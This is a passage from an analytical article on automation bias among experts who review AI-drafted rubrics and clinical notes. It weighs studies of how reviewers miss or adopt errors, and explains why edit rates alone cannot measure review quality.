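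Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the fall in accuracy reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The aneurysm experiment included unaided readings, but each percentage in its columns comes from only 30 readings. Sánchez also points out that the mammogram suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and that no patient depended on the readings.

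Physicians also give up their own correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions both unaided and with a language model's advice. Those who had been right unaided and then received wrong advice kept their answer 64.6% of the time, which means they abandoned about a third of their correct answers. Those who had been wrong and received right advice adopted it 64.3% of the time, so physicians followed good advice considerably more often than bad.

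Citations made them less discriminating:

| | Adopted right advice after being wrong | Adopted wrong advice after being right |
|---|---|---|
| No supporting citation | 34% | 8% |
| Supporting citation | 77% | 65% |

The physicians judged whether a cited source supported the answer. Those already inclined to agree with the answer may have been more willing to say that it did, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, when a drafted criterion cites a clinical guideline, the specialist should open the guideline and confirm that it says what the criterion requires.

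Knowing about AI's faults does not seem to be enough to prevent automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases for half of the physicians, and this group reasoned significantly less well. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

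It may not matter much whether the advice comes from a machine. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Schroeder's online workers also adopted about as many suggested labels whether or not they knew the suggestions came from AI. Both results suggest that much of automation bias is a general readiness to accept advice, so a project that used a junior colleague's draft instead of a model's might have the same problem.

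### When the machine misses something

Another experiment that Sánchez reviews tested what happens when an aid fails to flag a problem, which leaves the expert no suggestion to disagree with. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts while the researchers tracked their eye movements. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

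This is the strongest clinical evidence here about errors of omission, because the same readers saw the same cases with and without AI. The cancers were visible in the images, and readers working alone found most of them. When working with AI, readers seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find, which is similar to the credibility explanation for the fault-tree results.

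The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop from 71% to 39% is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in normal screening. The direction of the effect still matters for rubrics, because if expert readers overlook a cancer in front of them, a doctor could easily overlook that a question about the liver is missing from the draft.

### What haste does

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured whether time pressure makes reviewers miss more errors and whether it leaves them further from the truth when they miss one. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

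The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a particular DNA test. They counted a case as automation bias if the expert's first estimate, made without the AI, was correct but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both wrong.

They also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI. If $I$ is the first estimate, $A$ the AI's prediction and $F$ the final estimate, the basic measure is

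$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

An expert who first says 20%, sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that always lies between 0 (ignoring the advice) and 1 (adopting it completely).

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
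| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Average reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The countdown did not change how often automation bias occurred (about 7% in both conditions), but when the bias occurred, the estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

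The 7% is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared with the two-thirds of errors that Biro's physicians missed. The rate must have been higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right without it.

Around the 25% line, right advice corrected 29 wrong first judgements, slightly fewer than the 38 correct ones that wrong advice overturned, even though the AI reduced the average error. Some of these reversals would probably have happened without AI, since an expert who sees the same image two weeks apart won't always give the same answer. No group repeated the task unaided, so the number is unknown.

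Rosbach and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the experts' greater reliance on the AI when time was short, but the rise in reliance is too small to explain them on its own. Giving the AI an extra weight of 0.06 moves the final estimate by 6 points if the expert and the AI are a full 100 points apart, and by 2.4 points if they are 40 apart. The average error in the automation bias cases rose by 8.4 points. Either the experts relied much more heavily on the AI in those cases, or part of the rise was chance. With 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so chance is a real possibility.

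For a rubric, frequency corresponds to how many bad criteria get through, and size to how far a weight ends up from its correct value. Suppose a specialist would give the ibuprofen warning 8 points, and the draft gives it 4. At the reliance levels in the table, the final weight would be 6.1 without a deadline and 5.8 with one, so the deadline adds little here to the draft's already substantial influence.

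Reliance depended more on experience than on the countdown. It fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of years in the field, so an expert with more than 15 years would score about 0.18 lower than one with fewer than five. Only two participants had fewer than five years, so the estimate at that end of the scale is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that more experienced experts might also reject good advice.

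In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues started from the theory of insufficient adjustment and tested whether extra seconds help people move away from a model's answer. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, examines both of their experiments in detail.

In the first experiment, online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from a simple statistical model's predictions. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. The researchers reversed eight of the model's 36 predictions to see whether workers would notice. Workers with 25 seconds disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than those with less time, though the trend was barely significant.

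This differs from the pathology result, where a deadline did not change the number of overturned judgements. The tasks also differ. A trained expert can estimate tumour cells quickly by eye, while an untrained worker has to read through a student's details, and ten seconds may not be enough for that. Editing a rubric involves a lot of reading, so in this respect it is closer to the student task.

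In the second experiment, workers had 25 seconds when the model's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Other groups had a constant 18 seconds, a random mix of 10 and 25, or no model. One group also saw whether the model's confidence was high or low. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, even though allowing more time for low-confidence cases is a sensible way to divide a fixed total. The conditions that made workers less likely to follow the model when it was wrong also made them less likely to follow it when it was right.

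### Is following the advice a bias?

Collins argues that "anchoring bias" is the wrong name for what those workers did. The researchers had told them the model was 85% accurate and had chosen practice examples that matched that figure, but in the second experiment its real accuracy was about 60%. People who follow advice because they have good evidence that it is reliable are using information, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

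A short calculation supports him. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time alone, and that the worker's errors and the model's are independent. When the two disagree about whether a student will pass, exactly one of them is right. If the model really is 85% accurate, the chance that it is the one that's right is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.4}{0.85 \times 0.4 + 0.15 \times 0.6} \approx 0.79$$

A worker who believed what the researchers said should have sided with the model almost every time, unless the student's details pointed strongly the other way. With a true accuracy of 60%, the same calculation gives 50%, so siding with the model was no better than tossing a coin. The workers could not have known this until they saw the model fail.

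Collins thinks the more common problem is that people adjust too much. In a forecasting experiment he re-analysed, some participants could change ten of an algorithm's forecasts, and their changes made the forecasts worse. Sánchez describes a similar result from a medical trial. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access would have done better to follow the model more.

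The objection also applies to the pathology experiment. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is generally reasonable to give independent, well-meant advice about half the weight, and their experts gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.51. The experts still moved towards the AI when it was less accurate than they were, but they couldn't be sure which cases those were.

This argument is less convincing for Biro's physicians. The patient's message described textbook signs of ketoacidosis, which the physicians were trained to recognise. Even if the drafts had been right 99% of the time, reading the message carefully would have taken only a minute, and the error could have killed a child.

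The argument also doesn't extend easily to missing criteria, because a model's good record on the criteria it has written is very little evidence about the ones it leaves out. Giving reviewers more time on criteria with low confidence scores has the same limit, since a model can score only the criteria it has written.

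## What rubric-building projects record about expert edits

Some projects that draft rubrics by machine keep both the draft and the version their experts approved. Comparing the two shows what experts change when the rubric will determine real grades. Because nobody planted errors in these drafts, the comparison shows much less about what the experts missed.

### Fifty rubrics for software fixes

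The most detailed record is in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, by Shi and colleagues at Google. They wanted to grade patches, which are code changes that an AI system proposes to fix a bug. A patch can pass the test that exposed the bug without properly fixing it, so each bug needed its own rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each rubric from the bug report and the correct fix. The draft included the cause of the bug, a list of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable patches. One developer edited the draft and gave reasons for the changes, and a second checked them.

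The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. The median draft was 2,004 characters long, and the median edit was 276 characters. As a share of each draft's length, the median edit was 14% and the largest was 70%. Character counts are only a rough guide to an edit's importance. Deleting a long sentence about code comments can count as 200 characters, while changing "must" to "must not" counts as four.

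The developers deleted text from 39 rubrics, modified text in 14 and added text to only 3. Shi and colleagues also sorted the edits by purpose, and some rubrics had more than one kind:

| Purpose of the edit | Rubrics |
|---|---|
| Remove requirements that a correct fix does not need | 31 |
| Stop the rubric from accepting only patches like the known fix | 10 |
| Correct factual errors | 9 |
| Clarify the scope of the fix | 6 |
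| Standardise format and terms | 5 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the model writes too much rather than too little, and that its drafts give developers "a valuable scaffold". The edits support only the claim that the model writes too much. Other systems also write too many criteria. On PRBench, a benchmark of professional reasoning, Tkachenko and colleagues report that their generated rubrics average 38.8 criteria, compared with 16.6 in the experts' own.

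Three additions are much weaker evidence that the drafts were complete, because developers anchored by the drafts would also have added little. Nobody wrote rubrics from scratch for the same bugs, so there is nothing to compare the drafts with.

The model saw the correct fix, so its drafts may really have had few gaps. A drafting model that sees only a patient's question has less to work from. All six reviewers co-wrote the paper, so they understood the purpose of the rubrics better than most hired specialists would, but they also had an interest in the method working.

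### What the edits did to the grades

Shi and colleagues then had a language model judge 115 patches, once with the draft rubrics and once with the edited ones. Three authors had labelled each patch valid or invalid and settled their disagreements by discussion. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published rates.

| | Draft rubrics | Edited rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the authors' labels (kappa) | 0.38 | 0.57 |
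| Valid patches accepted | 29 of 44 | 41 of 44 |
| Invalid patches accepted | 19 of 71 | 22 of 71 |

Fairly small edits made a large difference. The judge accepted 12 more valid patches, probably because the developers had removed requirements that only the known fix could meet, but it also accepted about three more invalid ones. Both increases are unsurprising, since deleting requirements makes a rubric more lenient. Catching more bad patches would usually take new or stricter requirements, which the developers rarely added.

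The comparison also favours the edited rubrics because the authors used them to label the patches. If an edited rubric lacked an important requirement, the authors and the judge could both approve a patch that violated that requirement, and the results would still look excellent.

The paper also contains signs that the editing left mistakes in place or introduced new ones. Developers deleted several requirements as unnecessary, including "changes must be minimal". Unnecessary changes later accounted for 9 of the judge's 25 errors and 9 of the 34 patches on which the authors had initially disagreed. Shi and colleagues now propose a universal rule that makes any patch with unnecessary changes invalid, which would restore much of what the developers removed.

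Both developers also missed at least one wrong requirement. The rubric required patches to add certain software dependencies, so the judge rejected patches that didn't add them, even though those patches didn't need them and had passed their tests. The developers knew about this kind of error, because they had removed similar requirements from other rubrics.

### Why a shared rubric raises agreement

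Before building the system, three of the authors judged 52 patches for five bugs. Each wrote a rubric from scratch, using the bug report and the correct fix, and judged all the patches with it. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.31). Each then judged the patches again with a colleague's rubric, and agreement between two people using the same rubric rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. Three new people, using rubrics the original three had developed together, reached 0.66.

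As with pre-labels, this agreement doesn't show that the rubrics were right. If a shared rubric omits a requirement, everyone who follows it will tend to overlook the same fault.

The same study shows how strongly a rubric can affect a person's verdicts. When people switched from their own rubric to a colleague's, their new verdicts agreed with their old ones at a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49, slightly better than the 0.19 to 0.39 between different people using their own rubrics. Some verdicts may have changed for reasons other than the rubric, but the study can't show how many because nobody judged the patches twice with the same one.

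Writing separately also exposed disagreements among the three authors about the causes of bugs and about whether a patch could include unnecessary changes. They analysed these disagreements to design the template that the model later followed.

### What the review form allows

Some projects restrict what an expert can do to a draft. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with more than 60,000 criteria for simulated medical consultations. Most of the criteria concern information a doctor should ask for, so the liver question from the warfarin example would fit well.

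Three experts separately voted to keep or delete each machine-drafted criterion and could suggest revisions in written comments. The project kept a criterion if at least two experts voted to keep it, then merged duplicates and applied the suggested revisions. The procedure had no step for adding a missing criterion, though an expert could presumably have mentioned one in the comments.

Models had searched for gaps earlier. One scored the drafts for completeness, among other qualities, and another checked that they covered the warning signs in clinical guidelines. These checks may have worked well, but there was no clear way to add a question to the rubric afterwards if the models had overlooked it. Gong and colleagues do not report how many criteria the reviewers rejected or revised.

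The voting rule can also let bad criteria through. Suppose each expert independently notices a bad criterion one time in three, which is about how often Biro's physicians corrected the errors in drafted replies. The chance that at least two of the three vote to delete it is

$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.26$$

This is lower than the 33% chance that one expert working alone would delete it. There is a 70% chance that at least one of the three experts votes to delete it, so a project could catch far more such criteria by discussing every one that receives a single vote to delete. The written comments in MedDialogRubrics may have caught some of these cases.

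*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) gave experts more ways to edit but still no way to add a criterion. Experts had written the original criteria, and a language model flagged those that seemed ambiguous or combined several requirements. An expert could then keep, modify, split, merge or delete each flagged criterion. An edit log from such a review will contain no additions, however incomplete the rubric is. The Google developers could add requirements but seldom did, so allowing additions may not be enough to elicit them.

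### A second review by physicians who did not know the source

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics for Japan. GPT-5.5 drafted Japanese versions of the physician-written criteria, for example replacing a foreign emergency number with Japan's 119. For each criterion, a specialist could adopt the model's draft, use a plain translation, rewrite the criterion or delete it. Specialists could also add criteria and change weights.

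They adopted the model's draft for 80.7% of the 1,030 criteria, used the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4%. Additions were also rare here. The published totals imply that only 10 of the 1,022 criteria in the final set had no counterpart in the original.

Hisada and colleagues recognised that a specialist might anchor on the draft, so two other physicians reviewed every case without knowing where each criterion came from. At least one of them found fault with 5.0% of the adopted drafts, 6.7% of the specialists' rewrites and 14.1% of the plain translations. The difference between drafts and rewrites means little, because only three rewrites were faulted. The specialists' heavy reliance on the drafts looks mostly justified, and the blinded review is better evidence of this than the edits alone.

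The low fault rates need some caution, because the two reviewers seldom agreed about what was wrong. At least one of them flagged 65 of the 1,020 criteria. They gave identical ratings to 93.7% of the criteria, but nearly all of those were criteria that neither had flagged, and they faulted only about one to the same degree. Both may have faulted some of the others to different degrees, and some of the flags were probably matters of taste. But if most of the flags identified real flaws, each reviewer missed many that the other caught, and there were probably more that neither caught.

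The reviewers also had a finished list in front of them, so they could have anchored on it. But they graded a model's answer to the patient in the same session, which may have helped them notice problems that were hard to see from the criteria alone.

Adapting a HealthBench rubric was easier for the model than writing a new one, because physicians had already decided what each rubric should cover. The results therefore support using a model to adapt good criteria, but they provide little evidence about whether specialists would notice subjects missing from a rubric that a model wrote from scratch.

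### When experts cannot see what an edit does

Experts may also edit lightly for reasons unrelated to trust in a machine. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks to observe it. The developers drafted the evaluation criteria themselves, using advice they found online, and then asked teaching experts to improve them.

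The experts met in three 90-minute workshops, with two experts in each. They edited the criteria in a shared document and compared the chatbot's answers with the scores a language model had given those answers. When they disagreed with a score, they clarified wording, refined the rating scale or added context. But they could not rerun the scoring to see whether a change had worked, and Szymanski and colleagues say this is why the experts made no larger changes.

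Time and unfamiliarity probably contributed. One expert wanted to see the criteria in advance to connect them with their own work. Others struggled to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing," one said. A specialist in this position may have doubts about a criterion but leave it alone because they can't tell how a model will interpret it.

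The workshops don't rule out anchoring. The experts could have anchored on the developers' list just as they might on a machine's, and no other group worked with live scoring for comparison. But the workshops do show that light editing occurs without a machine-written draft, so light editing of a machine draft isn't enough to establish automation bias.

The reviewers at Google had designed the rubric template themselves, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for their small edits. But they wanted to see the effects of their edits. Shi and colleagues suggest that future reviewers test each rubric on a varied set of patches before approving it.

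### How flawed the drafts are

Edits are easier to interpret with an independent measure of how good the drafts were. Chen and colleagues cite a 27% gain in judging accuracy when human-written rubrics replace generated ones. The figure comes from RubricBench, in which Zhang and colleagues had language models choose the better of two answers in 1,147 pairs. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly 38.8% of the time without a rubric, 57.8% with generated rubrics and 84.9% with human ones, so the 27% is a difference in percentage points. Across the seven models tested, the gain ranged from about 22 to 28 points.

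Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected difficult pairs of answers. In many, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which explains how a judge without a rubric could do worse than chance. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. The generated rubrics also had no human editing, so the gap measures the flaws a specialist would start with. A competent review would remove some of them.

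Missing criteria seem to account for much of the gap. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash two randomly chosen human criteria for each question, it judged 75.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 58.0% using full generated rubrics. Deleting weak criteria, as the Google developers mostly did, would not add the missing ones. The gap was largest on safety questions, where the same model scored 25.3% with one method's generated rubrics and 91.3% with human rubrics that specified when an answer should be a refusal.

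Better drafting can close most of this gap. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that learns which criteria separate good answers from bad ones in difficult pairs. The method reduced the shortfall on RubricBench from 24.1 points to 0.3, although human rubrics remained better on safety. GPT-5.4, a newer model, reached only 60.3% when it wrote its own rubrics without the method.

*RubricRAG* compares rubrics drafted by Qwen3-14B, a small model by current standards, with physician-written rubrics from HealthBench. A judge used both sets to score physician-written answers to 300 questions. The answers averaged 36.6% with the physicians' rubrics and −3.5% with the model's. Scores can be negative because some criteria subtract points for bad advice.

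One of the paper's examples suggests how a sensible-looking rubric can produce such scores. A woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric rewards specific advice, such as massaging the uterus if she bleeds heavily after the birth. The draft has only general criteria about danger signs, emergency contacts and transfer to a hospital.

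The draft also gives negative points for good behaviour in five of its ten criteria. For instance, an answer loses 5 points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". An answer that meets all ten criteria scores zero, because it gains 17 points and loses 17. One that meets only the five criteria with positive points but gives all the dangerous advice gets full marks. A specialist who reads only the wording could approve every criterion, because each describes something a good answer should do.

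When the researchers gave the model rubrics for similar questions as examples, the average score rose to 40.8%, close to the physicians' figure. The share of physician criteria without a match in the generated rubric fell from 56% to 41%. These shares depend heavily on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. Under the stricter of the paper's two thresholds, 56% of the original model's criteria had no match among the physicians' criteria, compared with 9% under the looser one.

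### Human-written rubrics have gaps too

People also leave out criteria, though comparisons like these treat the human rubric as correct. In *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), three experts looked for faults in 85 rubrics, some written by people and some generated by models.

| Fault | Human-written rubrics | Generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Missing criteria | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Wrong objective or needlessly strict | 63.2% | 20.0% |
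| Subjective wording | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Several requirements in one criterion, or unclear structure | 26.3% | 60.0% |

The human and generated rubrics came from different benchmarks, and some of the human ones covered long research tasks, where there is more to overlook. The table therefore can't show that models omit less than people do. But if nearly half of the human rubrics lacked something important, specialists who write from scratch will often leave gaps too.

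In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), human-written rubrics for research questions won 28% of their matches against other rubrics, while rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge won 40%. Shah and colleagues found that, in their later experiments, clinicians' rankings agreed with a model's about as well as with one another's (a tau of 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.38 to 0.43). They attribute this partly to improvements in the generated rubrics and partly to scores bunching near the maximum, which makes any ranking less stable. Some of the differences between an edited rubric and one that a specialist wrote from scratch may therefore be improvements that came from the draft.

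## Edit logs from clinical notes, and what a low edit rate can show

The rubric projects kept records of dozens of drafts, or at most about a thousand criteria, but hospitals have many more edited drafts. Clinics increasingly use AI scribes, programs that listen to a patient's visit and draft the clinical note. The clinician edits the draft and signs it, and the hospital's record system can keep both versions. The main difference from editing a rubric is that the clinician can compare the draft with their memory of the visit.

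### What clinicians change, and why

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares 71,173 drafted note sections with the final versions that 241 clinicians signed at the University of California, Irvine. It counts everyday and clinical terms in each version, using a dictionary that matches terms such as "high blood pressure" to "hypertension". Everyday terms fell by 28% and clinical terms by 29%, so clinicians mostly shortened the drafts. Of the everyday terms they deleted, they replaced only about 1% directly with the clinical equivalent.

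The researchers then sorted the 207 clinicians who had more than 10 sections each into three groups:

| Editing profile | Clinicians | Average change in clinical terms | Sections with no measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 175 | −19.2 | 5.5% |
| Heavy | 28 | −142.1 | 1.7% |
| Minimal | 4 | 0 | 100% |

There are three groups because the researchers set the sorting algorithm to produce three. The four clinicians with no measured changes seem the most likely to have shown automation bias, but they may still have edited their drafts, because the measure counts only dictionary terms. Neither correcting a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg nor replacing one everyday term with another would change the count. Clinicians could also choose which sections to have drafted, so these four may have used the scribe only where it worked well for them.

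A companion analysis, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), classified 713 edited passages from 200 edited notes in the same health system. A passage could fall into several categories. Edits concerned tests and procedures in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Only 12% changed terminology, and 7% changed the tone or how certain a statement sounded.

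These figures suggest that clinicians mainly correct facts, but they don't prove it. The researchers did not check the drafts against the visits, so they could not tell a correction from a preference. They also had no category for shortening or reorganising, although they describe both as common. Cutting a repeated sentence about a blood test would therefore count as an edit to a test.

Clinicians also added text more readily than the developers who edited rubrics for software fixes. Insertions made up 556 of the 1,804 word-level changes in the 200 notes. Remembering the visit probably helped clinicians notice what was missing from the draft.

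Clinicians edit AI-drafted notes for many reasons besides correcting errors. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the same health system. Making notes more professional or quicker to read was mentioned by 26 of them, adding detail their specialty needs by 25, meeting billing and legal requirements by 25, and correcting inaccuracies by 17. These numbers count clinicians who gave each reason, not edits. One clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection. A neurosurgeon makes sure the note records the weeks of physical therapy an insurer requires before it will approve an operation. Clinicians would clearly make many such changes even to an accurate draft.

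Some edits also add information that was not available to the model. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined edits to notes from 30,000 visits drafted by Abridge, a company where all of them had worked. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs did not support, such as a test result the clinician had seen elsewhere. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 and agreed with 80% of the flags. Because only 20 were checked, the estimate is rough. The true share could be anywhere from about 33% to 52%, not counting any notes that the model missed.

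The same thing can happen with rubrics. A doctor who adds a criterion from a new local guideline has filled a gap in coverage, even though the drafting model made the best use of the information it had. So the edit shows that the draft was incomplete, but not necessarily that the model did poor work.

### When physicians also rate the drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis that collected both edit data and ratings of draft quality. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected.

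In the pilot, 337 of the 356 drafts (94.7%) had no significant errors, defined as errors rated 4 or 5. Only 68% had no quality concerns. Omissions were the most common problem, affecting 18% of the drafts. In a separate sample of 960 notes for which the scribe's vendor supplied edit data, physicians signed 143 (14.9%) without changing a word.

A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) connects the two results, arguing that people are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that anyone stopped checking. If the 960 notes were like the 356, physicians would have reported no problems in 68% of them, yet they left only 15% unedited.

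The figures don't show that the unedited notes were safe either. If physicians chose at random which notes to leave unedited, about 8 of the 143 unedited notes would contain a serious error. If they edited every note that needed it, none would. In the worst case, most or all of the roughly 51 serious errors expected in the 960 notes would be in the unedited ones. Distinguishing these cases would require ratings and edit records for the same notes.

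The 94.7% may be too high, because physicians rated drafts of their own visits and could report only the errors they noticed. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested.

Edit rates differed greatly between specialties, apparently for reasons other than errors. Ear, nose and throat (ENT) specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% for family physicians. Yet the ENT specialists reported no concerns about the 26 drafts they rated, while family physicians had concerns about at least a quarter of theirs. The ENT specialists' heavy editing probably reflects how they like their notes written, though only three of them took part, and the rated notes and the notes with edit data were different samples.

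Comparing edit rates across projects is harder still because projects calculate them differently. The vendor at Davis divided the number of words added, deleted or replaced by the length of the final note. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* counts the fewest character changes that turn the draft into the final text, and divides by the length of the longer text. If a physician cuts a 200-word draft to 150 words, the edit rate is 33% by the vendor's method and about 25% by the paper's. Correcting 5 mg to 50 mg adds very little to the edit rate under either method.

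### Where the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% comes from

*For the record* credits human review with the fall in clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that physicians at two American health care organisations dictated in 2016. The two percentages are shares of notes with at least one such error. Two groups of people reviewed the notes, with a professional transcriptionist correcting the software's text before the physician saw it.

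| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's corrections | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician's review and signature | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists' review cut the number of errors by 91%, and the physicians' review cut the remainder by about half. This is good evidence that review works, but most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, whose whole job was to correct the text and who could listen to the recording. The physicians had the harder task, since the remaining errors were presumably less obvious. Someone who edits a rubric alone is closer to the physicians' position.

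When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the physician to replace, and 16 of the signed notes still had one. In three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Noticing question marks takes no medical judgement, so the physicians who signed these notes probably skimmed them or didn't read them at all.

Zhou and colleagues could measure all this because they carefully transcribed every recording themselves and compared each version of the note with their transcript, so they knew how many errors the text contained before anyone reviewed it. The edits alone would have shown only that physicians changed the style of 71 notes, added information to 59 and deleted information from 37.

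### One edit rate, many possible rubrics

A little algebra shows why the edits are not enough. Let $q$ be the share of drafted criteria that are flawed, $d$ the detection rate, and $s$ the share of sound criteria that the reviewer edits for style. If the reviewer corrects every flaw they detect, then

$$\text{edit rate} = qd + (1-q)s$$

The share of criteria that are still flawed after review is $q(1-d)$. The log gives the edit rate but not $q$, $d$ or $s$, so very different reviews can produce the same log. In each row below, the reviewer edits 20 of 200 drafted criteria, an edit rate of 10%.

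| Share flawed ($q$) | Detection rate ($d$) | Sound criteria edited for style ($s$) | Flaws corrected | Style edits | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 0 | any | 0.10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A careful reviewer with a good draft and a careless reviewer with a bad one can both change 20 criteria, even if the careful reviewer leaves no flaws and the careless one leaves 60.

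If nobody makes style edits, a 10% edit rate means that at least 10% of the criteria were flawed. A reviewer who finds a fraction $d$ of the flaws leaves $(1-d)/d$ flaws for each one corrected. Biro's physicians found a third of the flaws, so they left two for every one they corrected. If reviewers also make style edits, the edit rate no longer sets a minimum, because every edit could be a matter of taste.

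Reviewers can also reword a flawed criterion without noticing the flaw. If they do this as often as they reword sound criteria, the edit rate becomes $qd + (1-qd)s$, and some of the edited criteria will still be flawed.

A change in the edit rate over time is just as ambiguous. Suppose a reviewer makes no style edits and the edit rate falls from 10% to 5%. The model may have improved, with $q$ falling from 0.20 to 0.10 while the reviewer still finds half the flaws. The number of flaws left in 200 criteria then falls from 20 to 10. Or the reviewer may have become less careful, with $d$ falling from 0.50 to 0.25 while the drafts stay the same, and the number left rises from 20 to 30. Taylor treats the amount of editing as an indicator of note quality and also proposes watching for unedited notes as a sign that physicians have become less vigilant. Both are reasonable grounds to investigate,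 but a fall in editing can't show whether the drafts improved or the reviewer became less careful.

The edit-rate formula doesn't count missing criteria. A draft of 200 sound criteria has the same edit rate whether it covers everything important or lacks another 50 important ones. A project can count additions separately, but three additions might fill every gap or only three of thirty. In *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter about clinical notes, Sorin and Klang (2026) point out that a note doesn't show what it omits and that later notes may copy an error forward. Rubrics could spread omissions in the same way if a project gives the model its approved rubrics as examples for new drafts.

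### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Estimating $q$ or $d$ also requires a fixed definition of a flaw. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. A language model listed possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each of the more important ones. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes.

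The researchers then repeated the check on 1,295 of the possible errors with the same model and evidence, changing only how strict the model was told to be. The model confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes counted as flawed. A physician on the research team judged nine possible errors that the strict panel had rejected, and all nine seemed genuine, so the strict standard was not simply more accurate.

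Rubrics leave at least as much room for disagreement about what counts as a flaw. One specialist might call a criterion flawed only if it rewards a harmful answer, while another might also object to a weight that is a point too high. A reviewer who catches every dangerous criterion but ignores the weights would have an excellent detection rate under the first definition and a poor one under the second. A project team therefore has to choose a definition before measuring anything and apply it to every reviewer.

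### Estimating flaws by planting errors

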